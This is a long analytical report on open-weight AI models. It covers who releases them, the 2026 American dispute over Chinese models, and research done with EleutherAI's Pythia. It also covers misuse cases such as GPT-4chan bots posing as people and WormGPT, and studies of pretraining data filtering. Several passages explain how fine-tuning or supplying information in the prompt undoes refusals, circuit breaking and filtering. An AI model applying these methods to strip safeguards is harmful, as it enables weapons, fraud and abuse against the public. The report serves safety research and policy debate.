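Lambert lists 18 key open-weight models released between February 2023 and August 2026, from LLaMA to GLM-5.3, and companies made all of them. A separate list of fully open models important for research includes BLOOM, EleutherAI's Pythia and the Allen Institute's OLMo. Lambert helped build OLMo and has no obvious reason to play down noncommercial work.

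The best open models from companies are close to the strongest closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the best open model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from many tests. On a similar index from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the gap was five points. The average gap on Epoch's index is eight points, or about four months of progress. These gaps change quickly, and stronger closed models came out later in September.

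Other measures also suggest a delay of months rather than years. Mozilla used data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and found a gap of about 4.4 months. Mozilla promotes open-source software and so may present open models favourably, but AISI, which has no such interest, made a similar estimate of four to seven months for hacking tasks.

People also use the open models heavily. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, eight of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 were open-weight. Chinese developers built seven of those eight. The figures exclude people who use OpenAI, Anthropic or Google directly, so they are weak evidence about the market as a whole.

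Volunteers would find it much harder to compete at this level now. Arcee AI, an American start-up with about 30 staff, trained the open-weight model Trinity Large on 2,048 Nvidia chips for 33 days, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Arcee spent roughly $20 million, more than three times Cottier's estimate of Meta's computing cost for OPT-175B, while EleutherAI's annual budget is under $3 million. Trinity Large still trails the best closed models on many tests.

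Profit can encourage or discourage these releases. Nvidia has invested heavily in open-weight developers, including Thinking Machines, Poolside and Reflection AI. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that wider use of capable models, open or closed, increases demand for its chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Debut X Post*. But one of Arcee's early backers told the Journal that other investors had repeatedly declined to fund the company because a successful open model would hurt their stakes in Anthropic or OpenAI.

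### The American dispute of summer 2026

Moonshot AI's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 led the American government to consider restricting Chinese open models. A year earlier, the government's AI Action Plan had described open models as a strategic asset. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were examining whether Chinese developers had trained their models with stolen American intellectual property. Michael Kratsios, a senior White House adviser, claimed that Moonshot had cloned an American model, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes X debut with urgent open-source AI plea* (2026).

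On 24 July, Huang used his first post on X to share the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which then had 25 signatories. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Palantir, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, according to AGI's *Che cosa ha scritto il Ceo di Nvidia, Jensen Huang* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported that day in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed.

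OpenAI had signed by the next day, according to TechRadar's *Open-weighted AI can 'strengthen safety and cybersecurity' and 'accelerate innovation', Nvidia says*. Google signed later. Anthropic remained the most prominent company not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he broadly supported open models but warned that people could misuse them for cyber or biological attacks.

The main practical disagreement was over distillation (training one model on another's answers), which Anthropic wanted to restrict. OpenAI had accused some Chinese developers of using it improperly, but the signatories called it a common and legitimate technique. They wanted the government to pursue particular cases of intellectual property theft rather than restrict open weights. Under their approach, Moonshot could face legal action if it had broken the law, but American firms could keep using its model.

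Most of the companies on each side had money at stake. Recht argued in *Public Intelligence* that a ban would have benefited only Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's decision to sign doesn't fit that account very well, though the company had published open-weight models and may not have wanted to appear opposed to them.

Mozilla reported that by September, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Throughout, the government had been concerned about models from well-funded Chinese companies. Kimi K3 would have remained online even if all volunteer development in the United States had stopped.

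## What safety researchers and misusers did with the released models

EleutherAI predicted that open models would help safety researchers, despite critics' warnings that they would also help people do harm, and there are now examples of both. Much of the safety research uses Pythia, a family of models EleutherAI released in 2023. The best-known misuse involves the older GPT-J-6B.

### What Pythia gives researchers

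Companies that publish a model's weights usually publish only the finished version, so anyone studying how the model acquired a behavior has to guess what happened during training. Comparing a small model with a large one doesn't help much if the developer changed the data or the design between them.

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models built to avoid these problems. The team trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, then again on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate passages. Within each set, every model was trained on the same text in the same order. The team saved each model 154 times: once before training, ten times in the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. It also published software that shows which passages a model was trained on at each step.

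By the team's count, earlier families had far fewer saved stages, with 30 in EleutherAI's own GPT-Neo, eight in BLOOM and two in Meta's OPT.

Biderman and colleagues put consistency ahead of performance when they built Pythia. They used one design at every size, although the usual advice was to avoid that design in models below six billion parameters, and were surprised when their small models did as well as Meta's. A company that sells access to its models has little reason to risk a weaker product for a cleaner experiment. Pythia is therefore a plausible case of a noncommercial developer making something the market would not have supplied, although a company, Stability AI, provided the computers.

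### What researchers learned from the models

Biderman and colleagues first used Pythia to study gender bias. They took four models saved with 7% of their training left and repeated that last part on the same text, with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They tested which pronoun the models matched with various occupations. At every size, the retrained models chose the stereotyped answer less often, and the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposite. The models' general ability to predict text barely declined. Because nothing else in the text had changed, the team could attribute the difference to the pronouns. Scores on a second bias test also improved, but they fluctuated during training, and the team could not tell whether the models or the test caused this.

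The next experiment asked whether a model is more likely to memorise text that it reads late in training. This matters for privacy, because a model may repeat someone's personal details word for word. The team gave the models the first 32 tokens of passages from their training text and checked whether they continued with exactly the next 32. It then counted the memorised passages in each batch of 512. The counts closely followed a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at random at a steady average rate. If that rate is λ, the chance of finding *k* memorised passages in a batch is:

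*P*(*k*) = λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

λ stayed about the same during training, whereas it would have risen if models remembered recent text better. A developer therefore can't protect a sensitive passage by putting it at the beginning of training. Biderman and colleagues still recommend putting such passages first, so the developer can check for memorisation before paying for the rest of the training.

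Researchers used GPT-J to study how a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) interfered with the internal activity of language models to see which parts the models relied on to recall a fact. Certain components in the middle layers mattered most while the model was reading the name of the fact's subject. The team could replace one fact with another by changing the weights of those components.

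*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended the method to thousands of facts at once, in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. One of its examples changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to baseball. The new answer had to stay the same when the question was reworded, because otherwise the model might only have learned to complete one sentence differently. A developer could use such editing to correct a model's errors without retraining it, but someone else with the weights could use it to plant falsehoods.

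A more recent study used Pythia's saved stages to ask when a model learns something. Researchers usually date an ability from the first correct answers. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, show that this can give too late a date. In the last step of its calculation, a model combines its internal state, *h*, with a list of numbers for each possible next word, *w*, to give that word a score, *h* · *w*. The model has to learn these lists, which He and colleagues call the readout, as well as how to form a useful internal state. A word's score can therefore change between two saved stages for three reasons:

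Δ(*h* · *w*) = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

The first term measures the effect of changing the internal state, the second the effect of changing the readout, and the third appears when both change together. To separate them, He and colleagues combined the internal state from one stage of training with the readout from another. After 1,000 steps, a Pythia model with a billion parameters continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When they fed the same internal state to the finished model's readout, the output was "are". The early model's internal state already contained the information needed to produce "are", but its own readout could not yet use it.

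The readout changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training. He and colleagues then trained several very small models on the start of Pythia's training text, in the original order. When they made only the readout learn faster, the gap between what the model held and what it could express closed sooner, with little effect on the model's final performance. A safety test that checks only an unfinished model's answers could therefore miss something the model has already learned. But the experiments covered simple tasks such as grammar and comparing numbers, so they do not show that dangerous knowledge can stay hidden in the same way.

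### Which studies company models could support

These studies needed different kinds of access, and company models released later would be enough for only some of them.

| Study | What it needed | Would a company's open-weight model be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Editing facts in GPT-J | Final weights | Yes |
| Changing pronouns late in training | A saved stage and the rest of the training text, in order | Only if the company published both |
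| Memorisation and training order | Final weights and the training text, in order | Only if the company published the text |
| When Pythia's readout develops | Many saved stages | Only if the company published them |

In 2022, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B were among the largest models whose weights anyone could download, so research on editing the facts stored in models depended heavily on EleutherAI. That research no longer depends so heavily on it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) examined GPT-J, a Pythia model and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and found that models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral and add them in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock. By then, a company's model could support the same kind of work.

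Research on training still needs more than final weights. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) follows patterns of internal activity through seven saved stages of two Pythia models. It tests the models on a part of the Pile that was not used to train them, which is possible only because the training text is public. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares pairs of Pythia models that differ only in their training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Researchers cannot make this comparison when a company publishes only one finished model.

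Organisations other than EleutherAI can also supply models' saved stages and training text. He and colleagues also used OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute, another non-profit. Companies could publish them too, but Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that few developers of open models do. They add that even research on closed models' answers is hard to repeat, because companies regularly withdraw old versions.

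It is less certain that this research has made AI safer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the study of models' internal workings and find it unclear whether present methods are good enough to deal with the failures that ordinary testing misses, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. EleutherAI's Stella Biderman is one of the survey's senior authors, so the doubt doesn't come from opponents of open models.

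Some of the research could also help people build more capable systems. In another Pythia experiment, Biderman and colleagues found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose subjects appeared more often in the training text about 45% of the way through training. A developer could use this finding to decide which dangerous subjects to leave out or which useful ones to add. EleutherAI was right that researchers would use its models, but they have so far mostly gained a better understanding of small and medium-sized models rather than proven protection against dangerous ones.

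### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a 4chan message board. Many of the board's users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views, according to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. The public collection he used contained over 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*. He then had bots use the model to post on the same board while posing as people. By his account, they wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days. Users were confused at first, but the number of posts eventually revealed that bots were writing them.

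Kilcher also put the finished model on Hugging Face. He had asked the company beforehand how to release it, but its feature for limiting downloads was not ready. Hugging Face at first left the model up but disabled the demonstration on its page. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued in a comment quoted by the AI Incident Database that the model was useful to the field and came with clear warnings. The company later restricted access, then removed the model. By then people had downloaded it more than 1,400 times, and several had shared copies elsewhere.

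Kilcher called the project a prank and said nobody had documented any harm. On the model's Hugging Face discussion page (*ykilcher/gpt-4chan*), he challenged a critic to name a concrete harm that would not have been possible with GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple list of swear words. Critics replied that insults can do gradual damage, much as air pollution does, even when nobody can trace a particular injury to a particular source. Kilcher thought abuse was so common on the board that one more source made no difference, but nobody seems to have measured how the posts affected its readers.

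The Gradient rejects his defence. Kilcher did not release the code for his bots, but he explained how he had made the model, published it ready to use and linked to code for running it, which saved work for anyone who wanted to build a similar bot. The Gradient also disputes one of the claimed research benefits. Kilcher had boasted that GPT-4chan was more truthful than GPT-3 on a standard test, but on the multiple-choice version he cited, both models did worse than random guessing.

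EleutherAI supplied the base model, but Kilcher decided to train it on abusive text, use it on people who had not agreed to take part, and publish it. He earned nothing extra from the video, which carried no advertising. Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich led a public condemnation of his actions, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. Hugging Face, a company, stopped further downloads from the model's main page only after the criticism began.

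### WormGPT

WormGPT appeared on hacking forums in mid-2023 as a chatbot that would help with crime. Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, reported that licences cost between 500 and 5,000 euros. The main developer, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, told the site that about 200 customers had paid and that he did not do it for money.

The link between WormGPT and GPT-J depends on the seller's word. Cybersixgill, a security company, reports that he named GPT-J-6B when someone on a Russian-language forum asked what WormGPT was based on. SOCRadar, another security company, describes a forum exchange in which he said he had used GPT-J and added training data focused on malicious software. He told Krebs on Security that he had used GPT-J since the launch, but would not discuss where the models behind the service came from. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo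 Alto Networks, says only that WormGPT was "reportedly" built on GPT-J.

The claim is plausible because GPT-J was free, permissively licensed and small enough to adapt cheaply. But sellers on criminal forums often lie about their products. Sophos found criminals accusing the makers of similar chatbots of running scams. Abnormal Security says most of WormGPT's successors were either scams or ordinary chatbots with their restrictions bypassed, though it considers WormGPT itself genuine.

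It is also unclear how much WormGPT added to what criminals could already do. The security company SlashNext had it write a message to trick an employee into paying a false invoice, and called the result "remarkably persuasive". Two readers who commented on the Krebs article thought the same message had obvious signs of fraud. The developer said WormGPT was no different from any other uncensored AI, or from ChatGPT with its restrictions bypassed, except that it had more data. Security companies have an interest in making such tools sound dangerous, and the developer, who was talking to a reporter, had reason to play his down.

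The evidence therefore shows that someone sold a chatbot for crime and claimed to have built it on GPT-J, but not how many people the customers harmed. If the claim is true, EleutherAI supplied a general-purpose model two years earlier, and the seller and his partners turned it into a criminal service. The sellers began blocking requests about ransomware, financial crime and several other subjects after the press took an interest. SOCRadar says more than a hundred outlets covered the service before it shut down.

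### Sexual images made without consent

The harm is much better documented for image generators. Kapoor and colleagues found that people used open image models to make vast numbers of sexual pictures of real people without their consent, and cited several cases with clear victims. Stable Diffusion, the best-known open image model of the time, was trained on part of LAION-5B, the index of captioned images. David Thiel later found links to child abuse photographs in that index.

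LAION compiled the index, Stability AI backed and promoted an image generator trained on part of it, and others altered the generator to produce sexual images. Users then chose victims and often shared the images they made. LAION made the later steps easier, but nobody has estimated how many of the images would exist without it. Stability AI might have found other data, and people could have used another generator.

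Kapoor and colleagues use this kind of abuse to show how to judge the marginal risk of open models. Their method has six steps:

1. **Identify the threat.** People acting alone or in online groups use software to make sexual images of acquaintances or public figures.
2. **Estimate the risk without open models.** People had long used Photoshop for this. By 2020, a single automated service on the messaging app Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women, two years before Stable Diffusion.
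3. **List the existing defences.** Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removal across several platforms. It is much harder to stop people using the software, because it runs on ordinary devices.
4. **Look for added risk.** Someone can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, and people with no special skills can then use it. A company that runs an image generator on its own computers can block such requests, but users can easily get round the restrictions on a model they have downloaded.
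5. **Consider new defences.** It is too late to take back general image models, some of which run on a phone. Websites can still remove versions made for sexual abuse, and governments can punish people who make or share the images. Enforcement is difficult when people share them through anonymous or encrypted channels.
6. **State the uncertainties.** Better safeguards in future models will not affect copies of the old ones, and abusers may move to smaller sites when the large ones act against them.

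Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here, even though the abuse already existed. Two of them work for EleutherAI and others for Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla. All of these organisations had reasons to favour open models, which gives their conclusion some credibility. The fourth step is harder for LAION, because it would require comparing the image generators people used with those that developers would have built from other data.

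The method's results vary by danger. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added little risk in finding software vulnerabilities, partly because they knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used the models this way, and partly because defenders could use the same tools. They assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. The hacking results that Britain's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 are a reason to redo that analysis.

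Researchers often leave out some of the steps. Kapoor and colleagues examined one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found that six had not made a complete case. Some, for example, had not considered existing defences. The studies may still have been right about the danger, but they had not shown how much of it came from open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with the tools people already have.

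Even a complete analysis would not settle whether to release a model. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method does not weigh the risk against the benefits and cannot cover dangers nobody has foreseen. They also left out an AI takeover, the risk that worried EleutherAI's founders most.

### Many small increases

Kilcher defended GPT-4chan on the grounds of marginal risk, comparing it with GPT-J. EleutherAI had defended its plan to copy GPT-3 partly by pointing out that GPT-3 already existed, so in both cases an earlier release made the next one look less important.

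A rule that limits each increase does not limit the total, as the earlier example of 15 releases showed. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the British government coordinated with experts from 30 countries, gives the same warning. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the problem a "slippery slope" and says that developers should not justify an open-weight model by comparing it with their previous one.

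A similar problem arises when several developers are dangerous at once. A reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines three developers and gives each an independent probability of 80%. If that is each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 99.2%, and it falls only to 96% if one developer stops. Each can then say that it adds about three percentage points to the total risk, although each is very likely to cause a catastrophe.

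One remedy is to compare every new model with the same baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers often do not make clear which they use. The first baseline is fixed, so it would show how far total risk had risen, which governments need to know to decide whether the whole series of releases has added too much risk. But it would also attribute to a new model dangers that would remain if its developer withheld it, so developers need the second baseline, which changes as models are released, to see what one release would change.

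The moving baseline can also encourage companies to relax their safeguards when a competitor does. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* points out that this can increase the danger, since some harms grow with the number of users. If one popular chatbot already gives bad health advice and a second starts to, more people receive it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's safety policy lets the company justify a release by the risk it adds relative to competitors.

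### Why a lack of reports proves little

Kilcher made a video about GPT-4chan, and WormGPT's developer advertised his service. Both became well known because their developers wanted attention. Someone who used GPT-J to write fraudulent messages would have had no reason to say so, and a victim would have had no way to tell which model wrote them.

EleutherAI could not have known either, because it could count downloads but not see what people did with the models. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers could arrange some monitoring with companies that run open models for customers, but a criminal can avoid those companies.

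The more likely people are to notice harm from a model, the stronger a lack of reports is as evidence that no harm occurred. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that criminals have used a model for a certain kind of fraud. If investigators would detect such use and identify the model 90% of the time, a lack of reports should lower that estimate to about 9%. If they would succeed only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 49%.

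Harassment and small frauds can easily go undetected. A biological attack that killed thousands of people would be hard to miss, although investigators might not learn that a model had helped. Several years without a known catastrophe are therefore some evidence against the claim that the models released so far make one likely, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes a little too far in saying that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models is not evidence of safety. Those years are much weaker evidence about more capable models.

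SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 computers in 130 countries that made open models available over the internet. The search lasted 293 days. On nearly half of these computers, the model could run code or use other software. A Reuters report carried by Carrier Management (2026) lists fraud, harassment, theft of personal data and, in some cases, child sexual abuse material among the potential illegal uses. The search could not find models running on private machines. Many of the models it found were versions of Llama and Gemma, which Meta and Google had released.

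## Whether dangerous knowledge can be kept out of a released model

EleutherAI proposed no safeguards for the models it planned in 2021, and many developers of open-weight models have since done little more than train them to refuse harmful requests. In August 2025, EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published evidence for removing dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. This works better than training models to refuse, but someone with suitable data and a small budget can still undo much of the effect.

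### Why refusals are easy to remove

Refusal training comes after pretraining and mostly leaves a model's hazardous knowledge in place, as the tests on Apertus showed. Anyone who has the weights can therefore recover that knowledge by fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that in earlier studies, at most several hundred further training steps consistently undid existing safeguards. Each step adjusts the weights once, so this takes very little computing.

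Some safeguards do more than train a model to refuse requests. Circuit breaking, one of the best, trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes text on a forbidden subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that it suppressed biology knowledge well until they fine-tuned the model. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, with no attempt to restore the knowledge, quickly made the safeguard ineffective. A business that adapted such a model to its own documents could remove the safeguard by accident.

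### A list of words and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues studied whether a model that had never read about a subject would be harder to misuse. They chose biology related to weapons but worked with proxy knowledge, facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to more dangerous ones. This let them be fairly open about their methods and results. They took their examples from the team behind WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge used on Apertus. The WMDP team had labelled 24,453 scientific papers as containing proxy knowledge and collected another 66,360 on general biology.

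The filter's first stage is a list of 6,178 scientific terms. The team had one of Meta's language models pick out specialised terms from 15,231 of the labelled papers and then check that each was relevant. They kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences in the two collections were in proxy papers. A simple program searches every document for these terms, and documents with fewer than two go straight into the training text. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way.

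The second stage is a classifier, a small language model that the team trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimates the probability that each remaining document contains proxy knowledge. The team set the cut-off at about 1%, so the filter removes even documents that are almost certainly harmless by the classifier's estimate.

One document the filter removed was a news story reporting that Brent crude oil had settled at $69.88 a barrel, amid fears that the Omicron strain of the coronavirus would reduce demand. The keyword search found at least two listed terms in the story, presumably because it mentioned the virus, and passed it to the classifier. The classifier splits long documents into chunks and scores each one, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the cut-off. The oil story scored above the 1% cut-off. The filter might well have kept it with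 a cut-off of 50%, which the team tried in another version.

The filter also removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, and the abstract of a review on whether infections help cause Crohn's disease. A model that answers medical questions could use the review. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably remove many harmless documents, which they preferred to missing dangerous ones. On one set of labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those with proxy knowledge, but only 44% of the documents it flagged had any.

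### What the filtered models knew

The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, using the same design as one of the Pythia models. It trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens from a mixture with more science and more examples of instructions.

For the main filtered models, the team screened the web text with the keyword list alone, which removed 8.42% of documents, or about 35 million. For the last 50 billion tokens, the team again used only the list for one model, removing 9.36% of documents, and used both the list and the classifier for another, removing 4.96%. It replaced the documents removed from the second model's data with others that contained listed terms but that the classifier had passed, so that the model would still train on a similar amount of scientific text.

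Filtering took 0.83% as much computation as training one model. Training takes about 8.32 × *P* × *D* operations, where *P* is the number of parameters (6.86 billion) and *D* is the number of tokens (550 billion), or 3.14 × 10²² operations in total. Building both filtering stages and running them over all the text takes 2.62 × 10²⁰. On the team's figures, about 70% of that went on preparing the classifier, which a developer could reuse for its next model. The computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text rather than the size of the model, so it would be a smaller share for a larger model trained on the same text.

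Measuring the models' knowledge was harder, because WMDP's biology questions are multiple-choice and easy to answer using shortcuts. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. Three language models also answered 405 of the questions correctly when given only the possible answers. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions and kept the other 868. In another version, they don't show the model the four answers together, but measure the probability it gives to each one separately.

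| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Keyword list throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Keyword list, then both stages for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |

When the team scored each answer separately, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of that may reflect skill at spotting likely answers rather than knowledge of biology. Their general knowledge scores barely fell, but a broad test could easily miss the effect of removing 35 million documents.

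The test also favoured the filter, because the keyword list came from the same collection of papers as the questions. The results therefore do not show how well filtering works when nobody has labelled the dangerous subject in advance.

### How much further training they withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the labelled papers, the material the filter was meant to keep out. The attack lasted up to 10,000 steps and covered about 300 million tokens. The longest comparable attack they found in earlier research lasted 3,000 steps. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered model's. The team estimated that filtering withstood more than ten times as much further training as the best earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, which had undone circuit breaking, did not restore the missing knowledge.

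Co-author Stephen Casper said in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2025), the third partner in the project, that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, since further training did raise the model's scores. EleutherAI's blog post about the research, *Deep Ignorance*, more cautiously claims resistance rather than robustness. EleutherAI does not expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hopes it will be enough against people who have little data.

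Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attack of ten thousand steps would take about $50 of computing. They treat this as enough to recover the lost performance, although O'Brien and colleagues found that their own models still lagged at the end. Either way, the cost of computing would not stop anyone who already knew how to fine-tune a model.

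O'Brien and colleagues made much the same point about computing, and argued that the data would be the real obstacle. The WMDP collections and tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and actually dangerous material might be harder to assemble. But the labelled papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research, so much of that money presumably paid for experts' time. Filtering would therefore do more to stop an amateur than a state laboratory, which already employs people who can choose the right papers.

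### Information in the prompt

A model can also use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. O'Brien and colleagues used another language model to help write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. A filtered model did little better than chance without the summaries, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant summary was in the prompt. Someone could therefore get round the filter by giving the model access to a search engine.

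Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupted the model's handling of the subject even when the prompt contained the answer. Combining it with filtering also protected against some other attacks better than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt, which an attacker with the weights can do.

The team also tried teaching the models false biology, hoping this would be a stronger safeguard than ignorance. They had a language model rewrite the labelled papers with errors and added the results to the last part of training. This failed, and the models scored higher than before on several tests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that reading so much biology-like text made the models better at guessing the answers, and that the scattered errors never formed a coherent false belief.

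In 2025 the team played down the danger of giving a model a search tool, reasoning that anyone who could do so could also use the tool directly, so the model would add little. Kyle O'Brien, the lead author, has since changed his mind. In a LessWrong post, O'Brien (2026) wrote that he had thought too much in terms of the chatbots of 2025. He already knows how to code, yet he now gets a great deal of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. A model that can act on what it finds could help someone far more than search results alone.

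He now worries that his paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering, and that companies may treat it as a complete solution. He thinks a robust safeguard would also have to stop a model from learning the filtered subject later or reasoning about it in context, and that nobody yet knows how to build one. A commenter on the post had seen little sign of companies relying on filtering this way, and asked which ones were.

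A reader of his original announcement objected that a model that had learned chemistry and physics might work out how to make a bomb, even if its training data contained no instructions. The models in the study were too small and too lightly trained to test this. They scored well below other open models of similar size on the same biology questions, and the team never trained them to work as chatbots or agents. If stronger models can reconstruct what the filter removed, a developer would have to remove ordinary science as well, which would make the model much less useful.

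### Facts and behaviour

Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for preventing bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from other researchers, one of them trained on text with toxic and harmful passages removed. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to fine-tune into helping with harmful requests, and it was much easier to get bad answers from it with prompts that contained examples of such answers.

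Their hypothesis is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be abusive or obliging without knowing anything precise. The two models were small. If the hypothesis is right, filtering could make it harder to use a model for biological weapons but would have done little to stop Yannic Kilcher from building GPT-4chan, because a model needs no expertise to imitate abusive posts.

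Hacking is a difficult case because it depends on both knowledge and skill. O'Brien would like to remove knowledge of cyberattacks without harming ordinary programming, but says this may be hard. Programming is also one of the main things customers pay for. Another reply to his post cites a Reuters report that Moonshot AI had reduced the hacking ability of a new Kimi model. The reply says the company claimed to have filtered its data, and describes the results on Moonshot's private tests as weak. A further reply says the company had not yet published the weights, so outsiders could not check how easily someone might restore the ability.

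### What OpenAI left out of gpt-oss

OpenAI also filtered the training text for gpt-oss, which it released in the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. In the model card, OpenAI says it removed harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, with filters it had built for GPT-4o, one of its closed models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the company's study of how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss, adds that OpenAI roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets.

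OpenAI also asked outsiders to review its pre-release tests, in which it fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful use. METR (2025), one of the reviewers, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. METR judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed each of the six most urgent. One of those six was to fine-tune the model on data that more closely resembled the test of laboratory protocols. OpenAI responded by using another of its models to insert errors into protocols and adding these to the data.

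Those tests do not show how much the exclusions contributed to the model's safety. Measuring that would require training a second gpt-oss on the unfiltered text and attacking both, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their much smaller models. EleutherAI complained that companies that mention filtering do not explain how they did it, how much they removed or what difference it made.

### Viruses missing from biology models

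Developers of specialised biology models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, have often filtered training data as a safeguard. The Arc Institute, an American non-profit, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants, animals and people, out of the training data for Evo 2, its model of DNA. The start-up EvolutionaryScale removed many viral proteins from the data for ESM3-open. According to Maiwald and colleagues, this made ESM3-open much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but only slightly worse for other proteins.

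The effect of Evo 2's data exclusion has been harder to judge. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes how to test it by fine-tuning a version of Evo 2 on the missing kind of virus and comparing its abilities before and after. Maiwald and colleagues cite another study in which such fine-tuning improved some worrying abilities. But without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, nobody can say how much ability the exclusion removed or how much of that ability the fine-tuning restored.

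Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own filtered and unfiltered models, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They followed the design of ESM-2, Meta's widely used protein model, which learns by filling in missing parts of protein sequences. In the strictest version, they removed every known viral protein in the collection and other proteins that closely resembled them.

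Filtering had a greater effect on larger models. One test compared the models' rankings of mutations by effect with laboratory measurements. Without filtering, the correlation for viral proteins was 0.196 higher in the largest model than in the smallest. With viral proteins filtered out, the gain was 0.071, or 36% as much. For other proteins, the gain was almost the same with or without the filter.

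Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the proteins they had removed, and the lost abilities came back. The table gives the computing needed to recover the ability to predict viral sequences. An exaFLOP is a billion billion operations. The prices are based on renting a chip for $4 an hour and running it at 34% of full speed. The study assumed these figures for its largest model, and the table applies them to the smaller models too.

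| Parameters | Computing to recover | Approximate price |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1.00–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 |
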